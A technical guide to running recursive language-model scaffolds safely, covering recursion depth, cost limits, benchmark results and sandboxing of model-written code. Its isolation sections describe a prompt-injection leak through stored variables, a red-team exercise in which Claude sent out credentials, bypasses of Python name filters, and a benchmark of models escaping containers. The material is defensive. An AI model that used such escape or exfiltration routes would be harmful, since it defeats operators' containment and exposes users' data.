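# Deploying recursive LLM scaffolds safely: sandboxing, recursion limits, budget caps and integrity checks

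## How a recursive scaffold works and what can go wrong

A recursive LLM scaffold is software that lets a large language model (LLM) answer questions about more text than it can read at once. A model's context window holds a fixed number of tokens (fragments of words), and the model's accuracy tends to fall as the input grows. The scaffold therefore keeps the text outside the window, in a programming session. The model writes code to search the text and split it into pieces, and that code can call further models to read them.

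The best-known recursive scaffold is the Recursive Language Model (RLM). Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first described it in a blog post in October 2025. Their paper, written with Tim Kraska, followed on 31 December 2025, and Metavert's *Recursive Language Models* dates the paper's third version to 11 May 2026. An RLM is a scaffold around an ordinary model rather than a new type of neural network, though developers can also train a model for the role. The three researchers found that RLMs could handle inputs up to a hundred times longer than the model's own context window, at a cost comparable to other methods.

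Unlike a plain question to a model, a recursive scaffold gives the model a place to run programs and lets it spend money on other models without asking anyone first.

### The loop

A run starts when the scaffold loads the input into a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a programming session, here in Python, that runs code piece by piece and keeps its variables between pieces. The scaffold stores the whole text in one variable, `context`. The root model, which receives the question and writes the code, at first sees only the text's length and a short prefix. *RLM*, the version in DSPy, an open-source library for building programs out of language models, works in much the same way. It gives the root model each variable's name, type and length, and a brief preview.

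In each turn, the root model writes code, and the scaffold runs it in the REPL and returns the printed output. The scaffold truncates this output to a maximum length (by default, 10,000 characters in DSPy) so that a careless `print(context)` cannot fill the model's context window. The root model sees only this output. Results the code doesn't print stay in the REPL in full, where code in later turns can use them.

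The scaffold is recursive because its REPL includes one extra function, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab named `llm_query`. Each call to it, known as a sub-call, sends a string to a model and returns the reply as another string. Since `llm_query` behaves like any other Python function, code can call it in a loop, behind a condition, or inside a function that the root model defined in an earlier turn.

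The run ends when the root model marks an answer as final. It can write the answer out or name a variable whose contents the scaffold returns. Naming a variable allows answers longer than a model could write in one go (one recorded run built a list of 10,731 pairs of user numbers), but the scaffold may then return an answer that no model has read in full. If the root model never marks an answer as final, a limit on turns stops the loop. DSPy then runs a separate extraction step, in which a model produces an answer from the run's history.

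Recursion depth is how many levels deep the calls can nest. At depth 0, the root model has the REPL but no sub-calls. At depth 1, its code can call plain models, which only read a prompt and reply. From depth 2 upwards, a sub-call can open its own REPL, with separate variables and turns, and run code that calls further models. Once a run reaches its maximum depth, the software turns any request for another level into a plain call. Greater depth raised accuracy on some of the researchers' tests and lowered it on others.

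### One question, 1,000 documents

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab published the record of a run over 1,000 documents, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the root model. The documents totaled 8.3 million tokens, about thirty times what fits in GPT-5's context window. The question asked who won the beauty pageant at a township's thirteenth festival celebrating a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment, without naming the festival.

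GPT-5 guessed from general knowledge that the stew might be dinengdeng, a Philippine dish, and wrote code to look for that word along with several others. In shortened form the code amounts to this:

```python
for word in ["dinengdeng", "bagoong", "Agoo", "beauty pageant"]:
    for i, doc in enumerate(context):
        at = doc.lower().find(word.lower())
        if at != -1:
            print(i, doc[max(0, at - 400):at + 400])
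```

The search took 0.16 seconds and called no model. The code had access to all 1,000 documents, while GPT-5 saw only some snippets of a few hundred characters around the matches. A snippet from document 6 looked promising, so the next piece of code sent it to a model:

```python
answer6 = llm_query("Who won the pageant?\n" + snippet6)
print(answer6)
```

The model that received this sub-call had only the text in its prompt, with no REPL and no access to the other 999 documents. The code stored its reply in the variable `answer6` and also printed it, which let GPT-5 read it. In the last turn, GPT-5's code made two more sub-calls. The first sent all of document 6 to a model again and asked for the year, the anniversary and the winner's full name. The second trimmed that reply to a first and last name. The run returned the correct answer, "Maria Dalmacio", and cost about eight cents.

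The person who asked would have seen only the name. It came from a single document that a model had read in full, which was enough because the search keywords were good. If the guess about the stew had been wrong, the search might have found another town's pageant, and the output would still have been a name. The check in the last turn offered limited protection against this because it went back to the same article. It could catch a misreading but was unlikely to reveal that the article was the wrong one.

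### Launching calls from inside a loop

Plenty of agent systems already let one model delegate to others. In most of them, according to Stanford's *Recursive Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, the sub-agents are a tool outside the REPL. The lead model asks for a sub-agent, reads what comes back and decides what to ask for next. An RLM makes the call from inside the code, and the practical difference is mostly arithmetic. A model that requests sub-agents one at a time has to write out every request. A loop costs the same few words whether it runs ten times or ten thousand:

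```python
labels = [llm_query("Which category fits? " + line) for line in lines]
```

If `lines` holds 3,182 questions, as in another published run, this one statement makes 3,182 sub-calls, and the root model receives no results until the last one returns. The root model in that run was Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and it did write a function that made one sub-call per line. On simple tasks, GPT-5 made about ten sub-calls where Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab responded by adding a warning to Qwen3-Coder's prompt, asking it to batch its work. With the warning, it still averaged around 500 sub-calls on the runs it got right in that benchmark. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer sub-calls, but a model can ignore a request in its prompt.

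Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a similar approach in Claude Code, a commercial coding tool. The model writes a script, which then controls what runs next and stores the intermediate results in its own variables. According to Anthropic, ordinary subagents handle a few tasks per turn, while scripted ones handle dozens to hundreds per run. Anthropic says it caps each run at 1,000 agents to prevent runaway loops.

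Users of that feature can read the whole script before it starts, depending on their settings. An RLM has no complete script until the run is over, because the root model writes each turn's code in response to what earlier turns printed. A reviewer could approve each turn separately, but a turn that looks harmless can contain the loop above.

### Four kinds of failure

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab set out to show that the method works, and they left several questions open. They describe the best mechanisms for guardrails as "highly underexplored", and say the same of tests on harder and more natural tasks. They also warn of side effects "like exploding sub-call costs", which they leave to future work. In the paper's limitations, they mention sandboxed REPLs only as a possible way to save time and money. A team deploying an RLM therefore has to supply most of its own controls.

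Some of those controls protect the machine. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* (2026), the page for their software library, says that the default setting runs the model's code in the same process as the scaffold, with some restrictions on available modules, and advises against using that setting in production. The code may be able to reach whatever the scaffold can reach, which could include files, the network and the key that pays for the model calls. Even without an attacker, a script that keeps copying a very large variable can exhaust the memory, and a clean-up step with the wrong path can delete somebody's work. Malicious users increase the risk, and the page calls the default problematic where they can influence prompts or tool calls. The control for these risks is a sandbox, an environment that restricts what running code can read, write, contact and consume.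 Code in a sandbox still needs a way to reach a model, so a trusted process outside it, the broker, receives each sub-call, checks it against the limits and forwards it. The library's cloud sandboxes already do part of this, since the host process makes the sub-calls on behalf of the code.

Calls can also multiply far beyond what the task needs. A loop can cause this even at depth 1, and each further level multiplies the total again. If every REPL session makes $b$ sub-calls and the maximum depth is $D$, a run makes $b + b^2 + \dots + b^D$ sub-calls. For $b = 100$, that is 100 sub-calls at depth 1, 10,100 at depth 2 and 1,010,100 at depth 3. Real runs seldom branch so evenly, but they do repeat work needlessly. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of the RLM experiments, found models that kept launching new calls to re-verify answers they had already extracted, with single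 queries often taking more than 700 seconds. In the original experiments, the median RLM run cost less than the median run of the model on its own, but the average cost more because of a few runs in which the RLM struggled to find an answer. The typical cost of a pilot is therefore a poor guide to the worst bill. Hard limits on depth, turns and sub-calls guard against this, together with a budget cap, which is a ceiling on money, tokens or time that software enforces regardless of what the model does. The broker is a natural place to enforce both, since every sub-call passes through it.

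A sound scaffold can still receive bad input. People use scaffolds when a corpus is too large to read, so nobody is likely to notice a folder that failed to upload or a contract that exists only in last year's version. The root model is also unlikely to notice, because it starts with the input's length and a prefix, and 990 documents look much like 1,000. A manifest, which lists every document with its source, size and cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), lets software find such gaps before the run. It does much less against prompt injection, which is text in the input that a model treats as an instruction although it came from someone with no authority to give one, because a hostile document can still match its hash. Stored variables create another route for attack. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injected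 program makes no calls but overwrites a variable with a secret, which trusted code then sends out in a step it was already going to take. The system can prevent this leak by discarding the injected program's changes to memory. The control for hostile text is therefore containment, which limits what a planted instruction can change or reach. Containment includes egress control, a rule enforced outside the code that limits which network addresses the code may contact.

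The hardest failure to spot is a wrong answer that looks like any other. When one sub-call in a batch fails, DSPy puts an error message in its slot and continues. In a Claude Code workflow, the slot holds an empty value, and Anthropic's sample script drops empty values before returning the results. Both choices keep one failure from stopping a large batch, but code that counts or merges the results may then be working from fewer documents than the user thinks. Models can also fill gaps from memory. *Think, But Don't Overthink* records sub-calls that produced mathematical and physical constants from the model's training when the task was to search the text. In a run that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab published, Qwen3-Coder had the right list of user pairs in a variable after its first step, but it checked and regenerated the list five times and then wrote out a different, wrong answer. The controls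 for these failures are checks on partial results and on the final answer, including a record of coverage, the share of relevant documents that the run read. Comparing Qwen3-Coder's written answer with the list still in the REPL would have exposed the mismatch.

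## Choosing how much recursion the task needs

Several of these failures can happen only if the scaffold includes features that a team could leave out. Code cannot launch ten thousand model calls if it has no function for calling models, and a model cannot delete anyone's files if it writes no code. The first decision is therefore how much of the scaffold to enable.

The simplest option is a direct call, with the whole text in the prompt. With a REPL but no sub-calls (depth 0), the root model does all the reading itself, and each additional level of depth allows more delegation. A team can also write the control code in advance, so that ordinary software splits the text, calls a model on each piece and merges the replies. The model then answers small questions and decides almost nothing about how the run proceeds.

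### Scores at depths 0 to 3

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder at every maximum depth from 0 to 3, on four sets of questions. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about a code repository. BrowseComp+ has questions whose answers are spread across several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model gets a long list of short questions and must work out, for example, which category is more common, so it has to label nearly every line. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all pairs of entries that meet some condition, which means comparing nearly every entry with every other.

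| Model and task | Direct call | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp+ | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp+ | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
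| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

OOLONG-Pairs is scored by F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong pairs. Direct calls scored zero on BrowseComp+ because the input was far too long. In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls.

The strongest evidence for deeper recursion is GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, where every added level raised the score and the average cost fell from $0.69 at depth 0 to $0.39 at depth 3. On OOLONG and BrowseComp+, GPT-5 achieved nearly all of its gain by depth 1. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder's score fell by 22 points between depth 0 and depth 3, while the average cost rose from $0.18 to $1.65.

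Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the drop to Python syntax errors. From depth 2 upwards the sub-calls also write code, so a model prone to these errors makes them there too, and the failed output returns to the parent call. In the depth-1 runs, they found far more errors from Qwen3-Coder than from GPT-5, even in runs that ended correctly. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Qwen3-Coder lost ten of the 22 points between depth 0 and depth 1, where sub-calls write no code, and on BrowseComp+ it gained 23 points from depth 1 to depth 2.

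Chance probably accounts for some of the pattern. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) reran the comparison between depth 0 and depth 1 with the same two models, and both CodeQA results reversed. Sub-calls lowered GPT-5's score from 65.2 to 59.5 and raised Qwen3-Coder's from 53.8 to 59.8. CodeQA has only 50 questions, so each one is worth two points. The OOLONG results were more consistent, with sub-calls raising both models' scores in both studies. That makes sense, because code alone can label a line only by looking for keywords, whereas a sub-call can read it.

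Alizadeh and colleagues also varied the text length and found that the RLM often did worse than a direct call below about 131,000 tokens, a length that fits in either model's window. They argue that recursion matters less than picking a good run, and tested this by running eight depth-0 runs in parallel and choosing among them by agreement, stated confidence and length. With GPT-5 this scored 74.1 on CodeQA, 94.6 on BrowseComp+ and 60.7 on OOLONG, ahead of a single depth-1 run on all three. The two approaches take roughly the same time, but eight runs use more tokens than one. Still, a team with money for deeper recursion could spend it on repeated shallow runs instead.

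### A reproduction on two other models

In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026), Daren Wang repeated part of the RLM work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and added depth 2, running each setting once on 20 questions. On a simple retrieval task, finding a number hidden in irrelevant text, both models answered every question correctly with a direct call. DeepSeek v3.2's accuracy fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. Kimi K2's accuracy fell to 90% at both depths.

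With 20 questions, those percentages mean three wrong answers at depth 1 and six at depth 2. If depth had no effect, three changed answers would all go the same way one time in four, and six would one time in 32. The fall at depth 2 is therefore fairly convincing, but the fall at depth 1 is not. The increase in time is far too large to be chance, though parallel sub-calls might reduce it. Wang used the original RLM software, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab say makes every call in sequence.

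Wang also tested the models on OOLONG, using texts of at most 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% with a direct call, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. According to Wang's appendix, the model had found the answers in the direct calls but had written long explanations instead of using the short format that the scoring required. Some of the 42-point gain at depth 1 therefore came from formatting, and a clearer prompt might have achieved that part without a scaffold. Kimi K2, which didn't have this formatting problem, scored 86.6% directly, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2.

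Wang sorts the failed runs into three types: the answers from memory and needless re-checking already mentioned, and broken output. Kimi K2 returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer, and the scoring counted it as wrong. This happened at both depth 1 and depth 2. Better software could prevent some broken output. Every recursive Kimi K2 run failed until Wang changed the scaffold to ignore the markers around the model's reasoning. Answers from memory and needless re-checking are harder to fix from outside the model, and at depth 2 more models can make these mistakes. However, the wording of the retrieval question may have prompted one of the answers from memory. It asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", and DeepSeek v3.2 listed those of nuclear physics.

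### A fixed plan in place of model-written code

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes λ-RLM, a system that keeps the text in a REPL but doesn't let the model write the control code. It is named after the lambda calculus, a formal language that builds all computation out of functions. The system has seven fixed operators. `SPLIT` cuts a text into chunks, `PEEK` extracts a passage, `MAP` applies a function to every item in a list, and `FILTER` keeps the items that pass a test. `REDUCE` folds a list into one value, `CONCAT` joins strings, and `CROSS` forms all pairs from two lists. An eighth operator calls the model and accepts only pieces that fit in its context window.

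A run begins with one small decision by the model. It sees the text's length and first 500 characters and picks a task type from a menu of six, such as search, aggregate or summarize. If the whole text fits in the window, the software makes a direct call. Otherwise a planner, which is ordinary arithmetic, sets the number of chunks per split, $k$, and the size at which splitting stops, $t$. The task type determines how to merge the replies. The software then runs a function that amounts to this:

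```python
def solve(text):
    if length(text) <= t:
        return llm_query(leaf_prompt(text))
    return merge([solve(piece) for piece in split(text, k)])
```

This function provably finishes if the model returns something for any input that fits in its window and the other operators always finish. Every split produces pieces shorter than the text it started from, so after finitely many splits each piece is no longer than $t$ and goes to the model. An ordinary RLM has no quantity that must shrink from one turn to the next, so it may need a turn limit to make it stop.

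For a text of $n$ tokens, the number of nested splits $d$ and the number of model calls $N$ are

$$d = \lceil \log_k (n/t) \rceil, \qquad N = k^d + 1,$$

where the extra call is the choice of task type. Take a corpus of 10 million tokens, with $t = 50{,}000$ and $k = 2$. The corpus needs at least 200 pieces. Seven rounds of halving give only 128, so $d = 8$. That makes 256 pieces of about 39,000 tokens each, and $N = 257$.

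The cost follows from the same structure. Let $C(t)$ be the price of one call on a piece of size $t$, and $C_\oplus(k)$ the price of merging $k$ results. Processing a text costs as much as processing its $k$ parts plus one merge:

$$T(n) = k\,T(n/k) + C_\oplus(k), \qquad T(t) = C(t).$$

Expanding this all the way down gives an upper bound:

$$T(n) \le \frac{nk}{t}\,C(t) + \frac{nk - t}{t(k-1)}\,C_\oplus(k).$$

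In the example, the bound is 400 calls and 399 merges, while the actual plan uses 256 and 255, so the bound overestimates both by more than 50%. It holds if a longer prompt never costs less than a shorter one and the price of a merge depends only on $k$. When code does the merging, the second term is close to zero.

A budget based on these formulas can be too low because $N$ excludes retries after failed calls and any calls that merge results. If a model did every merge in the example, that would add 255 calls and nearly double the total. The budget can also be too high, because some plans filter out irrelevant chunks before any model reads them.

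Roy and colleagues also derive that $k = 2$ minimizes cost, but this result deserves less trust than the others because their proof minimizes an upper bound on cost rather than the cost itself. In the example, a single split into 200 pieces would need 201 calls instead of 257 to read the same text. Their detailed algorithm uses a different, square-root formula for $k$, and their worked example has $k = 5$. The choice of $k$ matters, since random values lowered accuracy by 16.8 points in one test, but a team should find the value by trial.

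"Depth" also means something different here. The 8 in the example counts how many times software halved the text. Every model is a plain model with no REPL, so by the RLM definition the run has depth 1. More importantly, the team knows how many leaf calls there will be before the run starts and can price them. When a model chooses the depth, a maximum of 2 or 3 limits only the nesting, and the model still determines the number of calls at each level.

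Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with an ordinary RLM on nine open-weight models and four tasks. λ-RLM's fixed plan was more accurate in 29 of the 36 comparisons and about four times as fast on average. It won all 12 comparisons on the weakest models, 11 of 12 on the middle group and 6 of 12 on the strongest. Four of its seven losses came on CodeQA, two on OOLONG and one on retrieval, and nearly all involved a large model or one specialized in code. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 62.1% on CodeQA with its own code and 55.7% with the fixed plan. Models that program well can split a repository by function or reread a file, which λ-RLM's seven operators cannot express.

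The size of the advantage is doubtful, because the baselines look weak. A direct call to Llama-3.1-405B scored 35.2% on single-item retrieval, and no method in the study exceeded 52.4%, while DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 got every such question right in Wang's test. The models and scoring differ, but retrieval at these lengths should not be that hard. The study also includes none of the strongest models of late 2026, and its results suggest that the fixed plan's advantage shrinks as models improve. Apart from accuracy, the fixed plan is attractive for deployment because a scaffold that runs no model-written code has much less to isolate, and a reviewer can read the entire plan in advance.

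### What theory says about depth

The strongest argument for deep recursion is mathematical. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a model that can pause, open a fresh context for a subproblem and receive only the answer back. If no context may exceed length $S$, a model with unlimited recursion depth can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time exponential in $S$. With a constant number of levels, it can solve only the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to $S$, and a model that periodically summarizes a single context can solve those too.

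Simulating a long computation backwards shows where recursion's extra power comes from. To find what a memory cell holds at step 1,000,000, the model makes recursive calls to find what the relevant cells held one step earlier. Each call opens a new context, which makes its own calls about the step before. However long the computation runs, each context needs room only for the problem, a step number and a position. But the chain of waiting contexts can be as long as the computation, and without stored answers the model may solve the same subproblem repeatedly.

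The theorem gives a team no reason to prefer depth 3 to depth 1, because both are constant and the advantage it proves appears only when depth can grow with the problem, possibly exponentially. Recursion also doesn't remove the need to read the input. Yang, Srebro and Li point out that when the difficulty lies in finding something in a long input, recursion helps only once the relevant passage is in the active context.

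Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, call depth-1 RLMs "equally as expressive" as deeper ones, which seems to contradict the theorem. The REPL probably explains the discrepancy. Yang, Srebro and Li count a scaffold's working memory against the limit $S$, but variables in an RLM's REPL can hold far more than a context window. Code at depth 1 can therefore store a list of unfinished subproblems and work through them in a loop, so it doesn't need nested model calls to keep track of them.

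Depth may still affect what a model learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on one continuous record of a solution with models trained on subproblems in separate contexts. Given enough data, the two did about equally well on problems like those in training. On longer problems, the models trained on continuous records collapsed because they had learned shortcuts from text outside the current subproblem, while those trained with separate contexts stayed accurate. This supports isolating subproblems in models trained to work that way. A team that raises the depth setting on an existing model may see no such benefit.

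### Newer models

The most recent measurements show the same pattern. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, on eight long-text benchmarks in November 2026. It averaged 30.5 with a direct call, 36.5 with a REPL and no sub-calls, and 46.1 at depth 1, which adds sub-calls. The REPL-only version also had no limit on printed output, so sub-calls may not explain all of the gain from 36.5 to 46.1. Results varied widely between tasks. On the full BrowseComp-Plus corpus, sub-calls raised the score from 34.7 to 64.8, while on CorpusQA they made almost no difference. On ExpertLongBench, where inputs average 31,000 tokens, the direct call scored higher than both scaffolds. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older and weaker model, averaged higher with direct calls than with either scaffold.

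A model may not make sub-calls even when it is allowed to. Qwen3.8-27B made them in only 43.2% of its depth-1 runs, and about a third of the runs hit the limit of 40 turns. After training on examples of good RLM runs, it made sub-calls in 97.4% of runs, rarely hit the limit and averaged 58.5.

They then tested deeper recursion with chains of four tasks, in which each correct answer unlocked the next. The trained model solved the individual tasks 97.5% of the time, so it should have completed about 90% of the chains if the tasks were independent. It completed only 55.2%, because it worked through all four tasks in one increasingly long session. Adding a prompt that suggested handing the remaining tasks to a fresh RLM lowered the rate to 47.2%, while training the model to do so, with a depth of 3, raised it to 77.5%. The same recursion training lowered the rate of the original Qwen3.8-27B,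 which hadn't learned the individual tasks, from 19.3% to 9.9%. Deeper recursion seems to help when a model already handles the individual tasks reliably and has been trained to delegate them.

Organizing the work better within a single level of recursion can also help. In the original RLM work, hints on how to break up a problem raised GPT-5.2's score at depth 1 from 50.6% to 65.6% on a test of long reasoning. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a separate controller that reviews progress, proposes next steps and weighs their cost before sending out work. With 100 model calls per problem, this controller scored about four points higher than one that chose each action in a single call, though with small budgets the extra deliberation could hurt performance.

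None of these studies compares recursion depths on the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. These models write cleaner code than Qwen3-Coder, so they should make fewer syntax errors. They may also perform better with a direct call, which would reduce the benefit of recursion.

### A decision rule

A team can work down this list and stop at the first option that performs well enough on its own questions:

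1. **Direct call.** Try this whenever the text fits in the window. Fitting is no guarantee, since OOLONG-Pairs texts have only 32,000 tokens and direct calls scored almost nothing on them.
2. **REPL without sub-calls.** Use this when code can find or compute the answer, as with exact names, dates, totals or links between records.
3. **Fixed plan.** Use this when many pieces need a reader but the steps are the same every time, for instance when extracting the same clause from every contract. It suits smaller models and anyone who needs to know the number of calls in advance.
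4. **Depth 1.** Use this when many pieces need a reader and the right way to divide them varies from question to question.
5. **Depth 2 or more.** Use this only when a single piece of the work is itself too large or too involved for one plain call, and tests with the same model show a gain over depth 1.

The tests need more care than most published ones had. The team should run every option on the same questions more than once, and a sample of 20 or 50 questions is too small to reliably show a difference of a few percentage points. The team should record time and cost as well as accuracy, then set the software's maximum depth to the level that performed best. Setting it higher as a precaution would let the model use an untested configuration.

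## Isolating the code the model writes

Two of the listed options, a direct call and a fixed plan, run no model-written code. The other three execute model-written code that nobody has read, often many times in one run, so the next decision is where to run that code and what it can access.

### What the code could reach

If a company runs an RLM as an internal service and executes the model's code in the same process as the scaffold, that code can open any file the service can open, including other teams' documents. It can read the keys for the model provider and the database, because developers commonly pass these as environment variables, which one line of Python can list. It can contact any machine the service can contact, inside or outside the company. If the service handles several users at once, the code can read all their documents, because they sit in the same memory. The code could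 also change the scaffold itself, for example by resetting the counter that limits sub-calls.

Training a model well gives only partial protection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the request came from the user, little about it looked suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, through a network rule that blocked the transfer and a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach.

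### Why filtering names is not a security boundary

According to the *LocalREPL* page of its documentation, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's library by default runs the model's code with Python's `exec` function and blocks a few dangerous functions, including `eval` and `compile`. The code still shares the host's memory. Superagentic AI's version of the RLM also blocks `eval`, but it allows about 50 built-in functions, including `open`, which reads and writes files, and `__import__`, which loads modules. That is enough for the code to read a file of passwords.

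A stricter list would not fix the main problem. Python lets a program inspect its own objects, and every object links to its class, which links to other classes and to the modules that defined them. Code can usually follow these links to reach whatever the list removed. The defender has to close every route, and the routes change with the Python version and the modules in use. Python's own developers argued about this long before models wrote code. In *Challenge*, a thread on the Python-Dev mailing list, one of them found a first gap in a proposed restricted mode within minutes and told its author that there were too many holes to ever fix them all.

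Later cases support that view. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in smolagents, Hugging Face's agent library. Attackers could get past its Python filter and run their own code on the host. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-463* describes a new bypass in PraisonAI, another agent library, that worked despite fixes for three earlier ones. PraisonAI ran the code in a separate process, but that process could still run commands on the host. Hugging Face now tells smolagents users that isolating the code from their local environment is the only secure way to run it.

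Filters inside an application also can't track what the code does once it starts another program, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out. Rules enforced by the operating system apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. Filters can still prevent accidents. For example, blocking `input` keeps code from waiting forever for someone to type.

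### Seven kinds of isolation

| Isolation | What separates the code from the host | Start-up time | What an escape needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process, filtered names | A list of forbidden names | None | One route the list misses |
| Subprocess | A process boundary and any operating-system rules the team adds | Almost none | Nothing more if there are no rules; otherwise a gap in them or a kernel flaw |
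| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network, on a shared kernel | Hundreds of milliseconds | A kernel flaw or a careless setting |
| WebAssembly | Its own memory, and the permissions of the program that hosts it | Time to load a Python interpreter | A route into the host program, and permissions there worth having |
| Language isolate | A separate compartment inside a JavaScript engine | A few milliseconds | A flaw in the engine |
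| Micro virtual machine | Its own kernel on simulated hardware | Under 200 milliseconds | A flaw in the virtualization software |
| Separate cloud machine | Different hardware, usually another company's | Boot time plus network delay | An open network path, a stolen credential or a flaw at the provider |

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory and devices. The figures for isolates and containers come from *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, by Varda, Pai and Gupta of Cloudflare, which sells isolates. The figure for micro virtual machines comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and applies to E2B, a commercial sandbox service. None of these figures comes from a side-by-side test, but they are good enough to show that start-up time should rarely determine the choice of sandbox. In Wang's test, a 200-millisecond start-up would have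 added about 0.2% to DeepSeek v3.2's average time per retrieval question at depth 1. Start-up time matters more at depth 2 and above, where one run may open dozens of sandboxes.

A subprocess can provide weak or fairly strong isolation, depending on the restrictions placed on it. *sandbubble* (Stowers, 2026) uses the Linux tool bubblewrap to give a Python process an empty root folder, read-only system folders and no view of the user's home directory. *Running Untrusted Python Code* (healeycodes) describes a process that starts with ordinary permissions, imposes irreversible limits on itself, and only then runs the untrusted code.

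Containers are the most common choice for running agents' code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends stronger isolation for model-written code, because all containers on a machine share its kernel and a single kernel flaw can let code escape. It names gVisor and Kata Containers as mature additions. gVisor places a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the machine's kernel. Kata Containers runs each workload in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. gVisor slows down programs that make many requests to the operating system, but RLM code mostly searches text already in memory, so the slowdown should be small.

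*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models break out of containers. Each of its 18 tasks had a known weakness in the container or the system around it, and the model had to read a file outside the container. Large models did this reliably when the weakness was a common misconfiguration, such as full privileges or write access to a folder on the host. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time, and no model in the original group solved the two hardest levels. The researchers later tested Claude Mythos Preview with forty times as many tokens per attempt, and it reached the benchmark's ceiling.

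Those models were told to escape, and the researchers had added the weaknesses, so the results are weak evidence about the security of a patched and carefully configured container. They show that a capable model can find a careless setting, and many attempts cost about a dollar.

By default, DSPy relies on WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in its own block of memory inside a host program such as a browser. Pyodide is a version of Python compiled to this format. Tokarev and Pearl (2026), in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, examined seven products that combined Pyodide with filters on Python names, and in all seven they got from the Python code into the host program. The damage then depended on the host. Node.js normally gives its programs access to files, the network and other processes, while Deno, another JavaScript runtime, requires explicit permission for each. smolagents had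 given Deno permission to launch programs, so escaped code could launch them too. In another product, escaped code could run commands by a route that Deno's permission setting didn't cover. Pyodide is therefore safer inside a container or virtual machine.

Isolates are fast and use few resources, but they work best with JavaScript. Cloudflare's isolates also run Python, though Varda and colleagues say JavaScript loads and runs much faster for short pieces of code. A team with an existing Python scaffold would have to rewrite the REPL for JavaScript and test whether its model does as well in that language.

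A team that processes documents from outside the organization, or serves users it doesn't fully trust, should regard a gVisor container or a micro virtual machine as the minimum. Anthropic similarly runs code from its claude.ai chat service in gVisor containers. It put Cowork, a desktop product for office workers, in a full virtual machine because most of those users can't judge whether a shell command is safe.

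### What the libraries do by default

By default, the RLM library runs code in a filtered REPL in the host process, a setup its makers advise against in production. *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* lists six alternatives: `ipython`, `docker`, `modal`, `prime`, `daytona` and `e2b`. Switching takes one argument, and the cloud services also require an account. The `ipython` option also runs in the host process unless the developer selects its subprocess mode, which adds an enforced time limit for each piece of code.

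The library's makers describe Docker inconsistently. *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* calls the container fully isolated from the host, while RLM's *REPL Environments* groups it with `local` as non-isolated and reserves "isolated" for cloud sandboxes. It is safer to treat Docker as non-isolated, because an ordinary container shares the host's kernel. RLM's *ModalREPL* describes Modal, which runs the code in temporary cloud machines, as production-ready and essential for untrusted code or sensitive data. However, a team that uses a cloud sandbox to process confidential documents has to send them to another company.

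The library's training software runs code in local subprocesses rather than cloud sandboxes. Its developers chose this for simplicity and acknowledge that an ideal setup would use sandboxes. A team that trains its own root model should add them, because training runs also execute model-written code.

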